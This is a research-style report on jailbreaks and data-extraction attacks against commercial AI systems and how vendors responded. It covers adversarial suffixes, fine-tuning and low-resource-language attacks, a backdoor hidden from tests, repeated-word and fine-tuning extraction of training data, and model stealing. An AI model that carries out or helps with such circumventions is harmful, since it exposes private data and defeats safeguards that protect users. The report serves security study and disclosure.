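DALL·E 3 also used a language model to rewrite each prompt before the image model received it. The rewriting was mainly meant to add detail, but it also toned down harmful requests without refusing them. Among 33 harmful English prompts that the service accepted, the typical rewrite scored about 84% lower for harm than the original on OpenAI's own scoring tool. The rewriting was less reliable in languages with little text online, and in one of them the researchers got more than twice as many harmful pictures as in English. The two models could also interpret a sentence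 differently, so a request that got past the language model could still make the image model draw a politician whom the rules were meant to exclude.

The researchers found a more ordinary flaw in ChatGPT's web interface, which sent hidden details to the user's browser, such as the rewritten prompt and the stage at which a request failed. They reported this to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and the company acknowledged it three days later. They also gave OpenAI the paper before presenting it in August 2025. OpenAI is not known to have said publicly what it changed.

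Random delays would not hide the timing for long, because an attacker can repeat a request and look at the shortest wait. Villa and colleagues suggest sending each refusal after a wait drawn from the usual times for successful requests, so that timing doesn't reveal which requests were refused. They also suggest watching for accounts that send many near-identical prompts and get a mixture of pictures and refusals, the pattern SneakyPrompt's searches produce, though an attacker with money could spread the queries over many accounts.

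Hosted generators now commonly check both the prompt and the finished picture, but researchers still get past these checks. *JANUS* (2026) describes an automated search that treats the generator and its filters as a single black box, as SneakyPrompt did. Its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a newer open model, was 43.15%, compared with 25.30% for the best earlier method. It also worked on commercial models.

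Two other papers from 2026, *Reading Between the Pixels* and *TYPO*, exploit a different gap by getting image generators to draw harmful text inside a picture that may otherwise look harmless. Generators used to garble writing, and filters were designed around forbidden scenes such as nudity and gore. A filter that recognises only objects and scenes has no basis for blocking a picture of a page of writing, so a company would also have to read the text and judge what it means.

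### Grok's edited photographs

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had permissive image tools that let people generate images and edit photographs on Musk's social network X. By early January 2026, users were using it to undress real women and children in pictures. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found it producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent.

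On 9 January, Grok's account announced that xAI had limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot (2026), the restriction only blocked requests that free users made in public replies to Grok. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site, or in its app by pressing and holding a picture, and the separate Grok app had not changed. Even if the restriction had worked as announced, subscribers could still have made the images.

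California's attorney general opened an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or took other action, according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). On 14 January the company announced broader limits. It said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X would also block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where such images are illegal, including in the UK.

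The second rule depends on the user's location, so the same request could be blocked in one country and allowed in another. As announced, both rules applied to Grok on X, and it was unclear how far they also applied to the separate app.

The same day, Musk asked on X whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation and told people to reply below the post. A company can learn from such tests, but in a public thread everyone else sees a working bypass as soon as the company does. Yang and colleagues, Jones, and Villa and colleagues had all reported their findings privately, and only some got an answer.

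## How did companies respond to the university jailbreak reports of 2023?

In 2023, three university-led teams found different ways around the refusals that vendors had trained into their chatbots. In July, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that a program could write strings of text that often made a chatbot answer a forbidden request when added to it. In October, a team led from Princeton and Virginia Tech removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples. The same month, researchers at Brown University got past the refusals of GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, by translating requests into languages such as Zulu.

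All three teams reported their findings to the companies before publishing. The companies blocked the published strings within about a week. OpenAI now strictly screens customers' training data, but attackers have kept finding ways around the screening. OpenAI is not known to have announced a fix for the language problem.

### Suffixes that work on many models

Before July 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and vendors could often block them one at a time. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work with a program that searches for an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens added after an otherwise unchanged request. The suffix looks mostly like gibberish, but it makes the model more likely to begin its answer by complying, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

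The search needs the model's parameters, because the program uses them to estimate how each change to the suffix would affect the answer. Vendors of closed models keep these secret, so the researchers ran the search on open-weights models, mainly Vicuna, and looked for suffixes that worked on many requests and several models at once. Many of these suffixes also worked on commercial models. The failed attempts in a suffix search stay on the attacker's own computer, whereas SneakyPrompt, the program that attacked DALL·E 2, had to send its failed attempts to OpenAI, which could have noticed them.

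The researchers tried 388 harmful requests and counted any reasonable attempt to carry one out as a success:

| Model | Request alone | Best of three short suffixes | At least one of four suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
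| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the three short ones joined together. GPT-3.5 may have done worst because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, so the two models probably shared weaknesses. Nearly every automated attempt failed against Claude 2, though the researchers got a harmful answer from it after some extra work by hand.

### A few days' notice

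The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and published on 27 July 2023. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that they had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic "earlier in the week", so those three companies had a few days' warning, compared with the 90 days software vendors often get.

Zou and colleagues released their code and some working suffixes but held others back. They argued that the method was simple, resembled earlier published work, and would have occurred to any determined team. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, so they expected publication to add little harm for the time being. Longer notice before publication would have let the companies block the printed suffixes before anyone could copy them, but it probably would not have produced a lasting fix, because nobody knew of one.

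OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to make its models more robust. Anthropic said it was looking for ways to stop such attacks, and Google said it would keep improving the safeguards in its Bard chatbot. None of the statements Metz quoted described a specific change.

On the day the paper came out, Willison (2023) tried one of its strings on ChatGPT, and it worked. By early August each company had blocked the exploits in the paper, according to a Wired article reproduced in mesazona's *Defy All Defenses* (2023). But Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent Wired new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands more.

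The companies had blocked particular exploits, but the vulnerability remained. Developers can use adversarial training to try to make a model refuse even when they haven't seen the suffix before. They attack their own model, train it to refuse anyway, and repeat with new attacks. Zou and colleagues left open whether this would work for language models without making them less capable. By then, researchers had spent nearly a decade studying similar attacks on image recognition, where the most effective defences often reduced accuracy.

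### Training the refusals away

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike a suffix, which an attacker has to include with every request. A customer uploads example conversations, the vendor trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API without seeing its parameters. For example, a shop could fine-tune a model to answer shoppers in the shop's style.

The training looks for the change Δ to the model's parameters θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

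−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the standing instruction that comes before it, and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The sum shrinks as the model gives those answers a higher probability p. The formula doesn't reward the model for keeping its earlier refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how easily fine-tuning removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and from Llama 2, an open-weights model made by Meta. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' rules prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers with the most harmful grade:

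| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

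(The starting rates vary because the team used different standing instructions with different datasets.)

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter because they affect customers who don't want to weaken the model. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students and assumes the original refusals still work. They suggest the damage may occur because the model forgets some of its earlier training, or because training it to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse.

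OpenAI already screened customers' training data, but as far as the researchers could tell, its checks flagged none of theirs. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 openly harmful examples its worst grade, while OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 answers. However, GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples without openly harmful content. A screening system would have even more trouble preventing the Alpaca and Dolly results, because those datasets contain nothing harmful to find.

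The researchers also tried adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful training examples. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. A vendor could instead test each finished model before the customer gets access, but an attacker can hide the harmful behavior from the test. The team trained one model to misbehave mainly when a request included a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test instructions without the phrase and 63.3% of the same instructions with it.

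Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication and mentioned continuing discussions about making fine-tuning safer. They did not give a date, and OpenAI's reply is not public. They withheld the openly harmful examples but acknowledged that others could assemble a similar set. In a policy brief on the work, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

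### Requests in Zulu and Scots Gaelic

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) of Brown University used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. This required no search program or training service. The researchers grouped the languages by how much text is available for training models. People read the answers and counted an attempt as a success if GPT-4 engaged with the request.

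| Available text | Success rate by language | At least one language in the group worked |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guarani 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Moderate | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Plenty | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Mandarin 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 11.0% |

The same requests in English succeeded less than 1% of the time. Yong and colleagues think that GPT-4 had learned enough of the rarer languages to answer in them, but that its safety training, mostly in English, did not carry over. About two-thirds of its answers in Hmong and in Guarani were unclear, often because it identified the language or translated the request instead of answering, so the lower success rates in those languages do not mean that it refused more often.

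The 79% figure probably overstates the danger. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and got answers that were mostly empty or incoherent. One answer that had seemed to contain bomb-making instructions had no usable information about explosives when read in full. They also criticised the set of test requests, which Zou and colleagues had created and Yong and colleagues reused. Of its 520 requests, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness could count many times.

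Souly and colleagues proposed a stricter measure:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. For example, an answer that does not refuse, contains nothing specific and is only half convincing scores (0 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.25. A test that only checked for refusals would count it as a completely successful jailbreak. Yong and colleagues had themselves noticed that GPT-4's harmful answers were less detailed in the rarer languages than with an English jailbreak. GPT-4 refused less often in those languages, but an attacker would often have gained little.

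Yong and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI before publication, but did not say when or mention a reply. OpenAI had not answered a request for comment when ITPro published *Jailbreaking ChatGPT*. Yong's team published the full method because anyone with a translation tool could use it. Zou's team could describe suffixes while withholding some of them, but a description of the translation attack is enough to carry it out.

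### How the weaknesses have held up

Suffixes developed on open models work poorly on the closed models that researchers have tested recently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes developed on a small model from the open Qwen3 family and tried them on seven other models. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the Qwen family, they worked roughly 25% to 36% of the time. The study used the suffixes for prompt injection, so its rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

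*TAO-Attack* (2026) used a newer search method on Vicuna to produce a suffix that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rarely on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. That fits the idea that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 share weaknesses. Low transfer rates do not mean that the newer models are robust, because an attacker with their parameters could run the search on them directly, as anyone can with an open-weights model.

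OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data has improved. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that the company now rejects a whole training job if its filter flags a single example, and also checks the finished model. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that OpenAI blocked an attempt to train GPT-4o, a later model, on openly harmful data. The same researchers also tried an attack that disguised its purpose, which got harmful answers to 57% of test requests after about $85 of training. OpenAI paid them a reward for reporting it.

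Other vendors had the same problem. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported using fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, despite the companies' screening. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that as few as ten harmful examples could still remove a model's safeguards almost entirely. *TrojanPraise* (January 2026) assumed that defenders could easily spot openly harmful data and explored ways to hide the harm.

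A vendor can also have an AI agent inspect the training data and query the fine-tuned model. The agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) caught 56.2% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were attacks, it would catch about six and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs, so the vendor would need a further check before refusing anyone. The agent had more trouble with harmless data that accidentally weakens refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that this problem had persisted.

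Vendors can't close the language gap by blocking a string or rejecting a training job. Yong and colleagues called for them to test their models in many more languages and extend safety training to those languages. This would also help the roughly 1.2 billion people who speak languages with little training text and may get weaker safeguards in ordinary use. BGR's *ChatGPT 'Hack' That Used Uncommon Languages To Get Banned Info* reported a later attempt at the translation attack on ChatGPT and concluded from the answer that OpenAI might have fixed it, though one test can't establish that for every language. Villa and colleagues found a similar gap in DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting.

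## How was ChatGPT made to reveal training data, and did the fix hold?

In July 2023, a researcher noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt repeated the same word many times. By the end of the month, the researcher's team had found that the model was reproducing training data, as some of its output matched existing web text word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describe the attack in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They told OpenAI in August and published in November.

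OpenAI began blocking prompts that repeated a single token. In January 2024, engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox reported that repeated phrases still worked, and OpenAI blocked those too within five days. The filters stopped the known versions of the attack, but the memorised text stayed in the models. Researchers have since extracted more of it by fine-tuning the models, and have got newer models to reproduce large parts of books.

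### Which text counts as memorised?

Nasr and colleagues call a passage extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can make the model reproduce it exactly. In symbols, a passage x from the training data qualifies if that person can construct a prompt p for which

Gen(p) = x

where Gen is the process by which the model generates text. Researchers who do have the training data can use an easier test. They enter the words that came just before a passage and see whether the model continues with it. Passages that pass this test are discoverably memorised.

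Earlier studies had found that many models could complete about 1% of their training data in the easier test. But an attack on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, had confirmed only about 600 memorised passages, because the researchers had to check suspicious outputs by hand on Google. Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on open models and automated the checking. They found hundreds of thousands to millions of distinct passages per model, so slow checking had caused most of the gap.

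OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so the team combined four large public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte substitute. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, appeared there exactly. To choose that length, they checked how much news articles overlapped with training text older than the articles. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive matches, such as long runs of spaces.

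Reading 9 terabytes for every output would have taken too long, so the team built a suffix array, a kind of alphabetical index. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs in the word begins at least one of these suffixes. To look for "nan", a program keeps halving the list until it reaches "nana". Even a list of nine trillion suffixes needs only about 43 steps. The index filled 45 terabytes, and building and searching it took three weeks on one large machine.

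The test misses many outputs that appear on the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, but only 70 were in their own collection. Their figures for ChatGPT are therefore probably too low.

### What happened when ChatGPT repeated a word

The researchers first tried a standard attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered through its API. They gave it short random snippets from Wikipedia and asked it to continue them. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a memorised passage, compared with at least 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation. Either ChatGPT had memorised very little, or its alignment training was keeping it from reproducing what it had memorised.

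The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It usually repeated the word several hundred times before it diverged, abandoning the task and producing unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some came straight from the training data. The share of memorised tokens rose about 150-fold, to roughly 3%.

With $200 worth of queries, the team extracted over 10,000 different memorised examples. These included paragraphs from novels, all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", computer code, a bitcoin address and sexually explicit text. The longest example was more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service.

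More queries would have produced more. Over 93% of the memorised strings turned up only once, which suggests that the team had seen a small part of the total. A method called Good–Turing estimation makes this idea precise. In its simplest form, the chance that the next memorised string will be a new one is about

n₁ / N

where n₁ is the number of strings seen exactly once and N is the total number of sightings. If 80 of 100 sightings were of strings that never recurred, for example, the next would be new about 80% of the time. Using a refined version of the method, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They thought the real number was more likely in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text, but that guess assumes that ChatGPT resembles a smaller open model they had studied in more depth.

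The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email and home addresses, social media handles, and names with birthdays. They found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them, including a person's email signature with private contact details. When an output seemed to contain personal information, the information was real in 85.8% of cases and invented in the rest. A later version of the study puts the share of outputs with memorised personal information lower, at 9.5%, but it used a different automated tool and counted only phone numbers and email addresses.

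The attack was of limited use against a particular person, because an attacker couldn't choose whose details would appear and the details had been on the web at some point. But people who had taken down a page with their phone number had no way to remove the number from the model.

A company that ran the usual tests on only the finished chatbot could easily have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing. In one such test, the researchers took the 1,000 longest training passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced, entered each without its last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model without conversation training completed 75%.

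### Why repetition has this effect

Nasr and colleagues suspected that the repetition made the model act as if a new document had begun. During training, developers join many documents with a marker between them, and the model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. OpenAI prevents users from entering the marker, but a long run of one word may have a similar effect.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed explanation, based on several open models. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier token. Models tend to give a very large weight to the first token of a text, which seems to help them write fluently. In Llama 2, the first layer recognises this token because, with nothing before it, the token can attend only to itself.

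A long repetition confuses that layer. As the run of identical tokens grows, the text before it counts for less and less. Suppose, for simplicity, that the layer gave every token the same weight. An instruction of k tokens followed by n copies of a word would then receive this share of the attention:

k / (k + n)

If a prompt contains a 10-token instruction and 990 copies of a one-token word, the instruction makes up 1% of it. Yona and colleagues proved that as the number of copies grows, the last one becomes indistinguishable to the model from the same word on its own. The model therefore treats the repeated tokens as if they were first tokens, and its normal processing breaks down.

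This accounts for the divergence, but Yona and colleagues could not explain why the text that follows is sometimes copied from training data. They also had no access to ChatGPT's parameters, so the details of its failure may be different.

### The 90 days before publication

According to the researchers, Nasr first saw the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. The team understood it on 31 July, when they found long stretches of the output in one of the public text collections. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models they had tested.

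Nasr and colleagues report that several independent researchers came across the same behaviour in early August but, like the team at first, did not realise that the output was training data. BGR's *This Bizarre Trick Broke ChatGPT's Computer Brain* describes a Reddit user who asked ChatGPT to repeat the letter A and got what looked like an advertisement from a French bulldog breeder. BGR's writer tried several letters without success and wondered whether OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

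Dropbox's engineers had come close to discovering that the models could reveal training data even earlier. In April 2023 they found that repeated sequences of characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions, and they published this over the summer. They assumed the strange answers were hallucinations, or text the model had made up.

The trick was already public, so the team's silence hid the fact that the strange text was real training data, which was what an attacker most needed to know. Nobody is known to have worked this out and used it before November, so the silence may have helped. But the evidence was public, and anyone who searched for a suspicious paragraph online might have made the connection. It is unclear whether Google Project Zero's current exception for flaws that are already public would have covered this case, since the public could see the prompts but didn't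 know their significance.

### OpenAI's first filter

Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the vulnerability but did not say what OpenAI had changed. Most of the evidence about the fix comes from people who tried the attack afterwards.

Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two Dropbox engineers, report in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI started filtering prompts that repeated a single token many times around when the paper came out. On 4 January 2024, the API rejected such a prompt outright.

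In December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever now triggered a warning about the terms of service and content policy. When users asked why, it replied that repeating words could be "spammy or unhelpful", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. That reply is poor evidence of OpenAI's reasons, since a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without any information about why its developer made a change.

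After the paper came out, a reporter tried the attack on three services for The Decoder's article *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. GPT-4 blocked it. GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's API repeated the word endlessly and revealed nothing. But a version of GPT-3.5 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, still switched from repeating the word to producing unrelated text. The reporter could not confirm that this text came from the training data.

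The difference between the two companies' services suggests that at least part of OpenAI's fix was outside the model itself, and that Microsoft's service did not yet include that part. Microsoft may also have been running an older version of the model. Either way, developers who used GPT-3.5 through Azure could not assume that OpenAI's fix applied.

### Dropbox finds the gap

Dropbox uses OpenAI's models in its own products, so its engineers kept testing them. In early January 2024 they found, partly by chance, that the filter did not catch a two-token phrase repeated thousands of times. On GPT-3.5, one such phrase produced several sentences from a programming tool's manual. On GPT-4, another produced a passage from the Book of Genesis.

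OpenAI's filter closely matched the published research. Nasr and colleagues had written that ChatGPT never diverged when they asked it to repeat multi-token words. In tests on the related model without conversation training, the chance that it would continue repeating a single-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. With multi-token words, the chance stayed above 99% even after thousands of repetitions, so a filter for single tokens must have looked sufficient. But Dropbox put thousands of copies into the prompt itself, and multi-token phrases then worked too.

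The Dropbox examples are weaker evidence of memorisation than those in the original study. The longest exact match Breitenbach and Wood show is 43 tokens, too short to pass that study's 50-token test, although several shorter matches from the same page make coincidence unlikely. The Bible passage closely followed one modern translation but differed in places, and it did not appear every time. Neither text was private, and the engineers did not measure how often the attack worked. But they showed that the filter had a gap and that GPT-4, which the first paper had not tested, could also diverge into memorised text.

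On 8 January, the day Dropbox recorded the manual text, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit in which the New York Times alleged that ChatGPT had reproduced its copyrighted articles. OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero" and said the newspaper might have manipulated its prompts (Fortune, 2024). Copying may well have been rare in ordinary use, but the research paper and the Dropbox tests both concerned deliberate attempts to cause it.

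Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January through OpenAI's disclosure address. OpenAI asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing and soon confirmed that both models had training-data extraction vulnerabilities. By 29 January, OpenAI's filter was blocking repeated phrases. OpenAI then let Dropbox publish early, on 19 March, 55 days after the report.

Dropbox also reported that a short request to repeat a phrase forever could keep GPT-4 running for more than ten minutes. An attacker could send many such requests to run up a customer's bill or slow down a service. OpenAI added a time limit but did not confirm that it considered this a bug.

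### Training the model to continue text

In 2025, Nasr, Rando and colleagues published an expanded study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They reported 27,171 extracted training examples, up from the count in the original $200 attack. They also described a way to extract training data that the filters on repeated tokens did not block.

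The team's new method was fine-tuning, which other researchers had already used to weaken refusals. The team gave OpenAI's fine-tuning service 1,000 examples in which the user enters the first few tokens of a text and the assistant replies with the full text. This taught the model to continue text again, as a base model does. Training cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had given the team special access to.

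They tried two sets of examples. One contained ordinary documents from a public collection, and the other contained passages that ChatGPT had revealed in the repeated-word attack. The table shows how much of each model's output was memorised text, not counting anything from the examples themselves:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on extracted passages |
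|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning also let an attacker choose what to look for. The researchers entered the beginning of a document and checked whether the model continued it exactly for the next 50 tokens. It did so for more than 75% of passages that they already knew it had memorised, and for about 4% of excerpts from published books. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reconstructed parts of New York Times articles. The attacker needs the beginning of the document, so this works better for recovering the rest of a known article than for discovering secrets. The fine-tuned models produced very few phone numbers or email addresses.

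The repeated-word attack worked much less well on other companies' models. All 12 open models the team tested diverged, but they almost never produced memorised text when they did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released after the first paper, diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were memorised, and they came from 23 documents. The Gemini test cost $113, or about $5 per document, compared with less than a cent per example from ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT was unusually vulnerable because OpenAI had trained it on the same text many times.

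### What the filters left in place

OpenAI's filters blocked a cheap way to extract ChatGPT's training data that anyone with an account could use. This was worth doing, particularly to protect the people whose contact details the model had memorised. But, as the researchers had warned, blocking a prompt did not fix the underlying vulnerability.

Yona and colleagues worked out how repetition confused Llama 2, then caused the same internal failure with tokens that did not repeat, which a repetition filter would miss. They did not measure how much training data this revealed. They also wrote a small patch that prevents the model from treating later tokens as first tokens. It changed scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. The patch addresses the internal failure, which a filter does not, but Yona and colleagues say it does not completely solve the problem, and it leaves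 the memorised text in the model.

OpenAI may have since made its models more stable. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports a repeated-word test in which GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged into other text. The researchers did not try to extract training data from either model.

Newer models have still memorised a great deal. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. If a model complied, they asked it to go on until it refused, reached the end or used up their query budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. With the other two, the researchers used an automated jailbreak that tries many small variations of the request until one succeeds. These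 were their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Variations tried | Share of the book recovered almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a fair ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case because the web contains so many copies of it and quotations from it. The team tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text.

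On 9 September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies that they would publish their findings after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though the researchers do not link this to their report. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies could not have blocked it with a simple prompt filter, because asking a model to continue a text is a normal request.

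Fine-tuning can also still extract training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. After training on novels by Haruki Murakami alone, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors when prompted only with summaries. Training on computer-generated stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning on real books restores the models' ability to reproduce other books from their original training.

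Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but their measure counts every matching run of five words or more. On average, the models trained on another author's work reproduced 48.5% of a book, and only 5.6% of that came from runs of at least 50 words. Long runs made up much more of a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. Before fine-tuning, its longest run from any of the 81 test books was 26 words.

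The same study gives the clearest evidence that alignment training hides memorised text without removing it. Meta has released both the base model and the aligned version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could compare them on the same books. The base model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Alignment training cut this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

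*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems for measuring AI models, after its own testing showed that leading models had memorised the reference solutions and could reproduce them almost word for word. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), fine-tuning would very plausibly uncover large amounts of copyrighted text not yet found in the leading models.

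Unlike outside researchers, a vendor holds the training data and can compare a model's answers with it before users see them. Google appears to do something similar for books. Gemini often gave Liu and colleagues an empty answer with a notice naming the book it would have quoted. Such a filter doesn't depend on the attacker's prompt, but it can miss slightly altered text, and the vendor has to decide which works to protect.

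Developers can also remove duplicate documents before training, since models memorise repeated text more readily. This only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text in the open models that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2023. The researchers blamed the removal method, which was too coarse to catch many repeated passages.

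## How was part of a commercial model stolen through its API, and what closed the gap?

In March 2024, several of the researchers who had made ChatGPT reveal its training data showed that an API customer could also copy part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report extracting the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that copying its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

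The attack combined two ordinary API options. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. Google and OpenAI restricted using them together before the paper came out, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible.

### How a model scores the next token

A language model chooses its next token in two stages. Most of the network turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(p). The number h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The final layer then multiplies this vector by a large table of numbers, the embedding projection matrix W:

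z = W · g(p)

W has h columns and one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, so z contains one score per token. These scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. APIs usually report the logarithm of a probability, or log-probability, which for token i is

yᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ))

where l is the size of the vocabulary. The part after the minus sign is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

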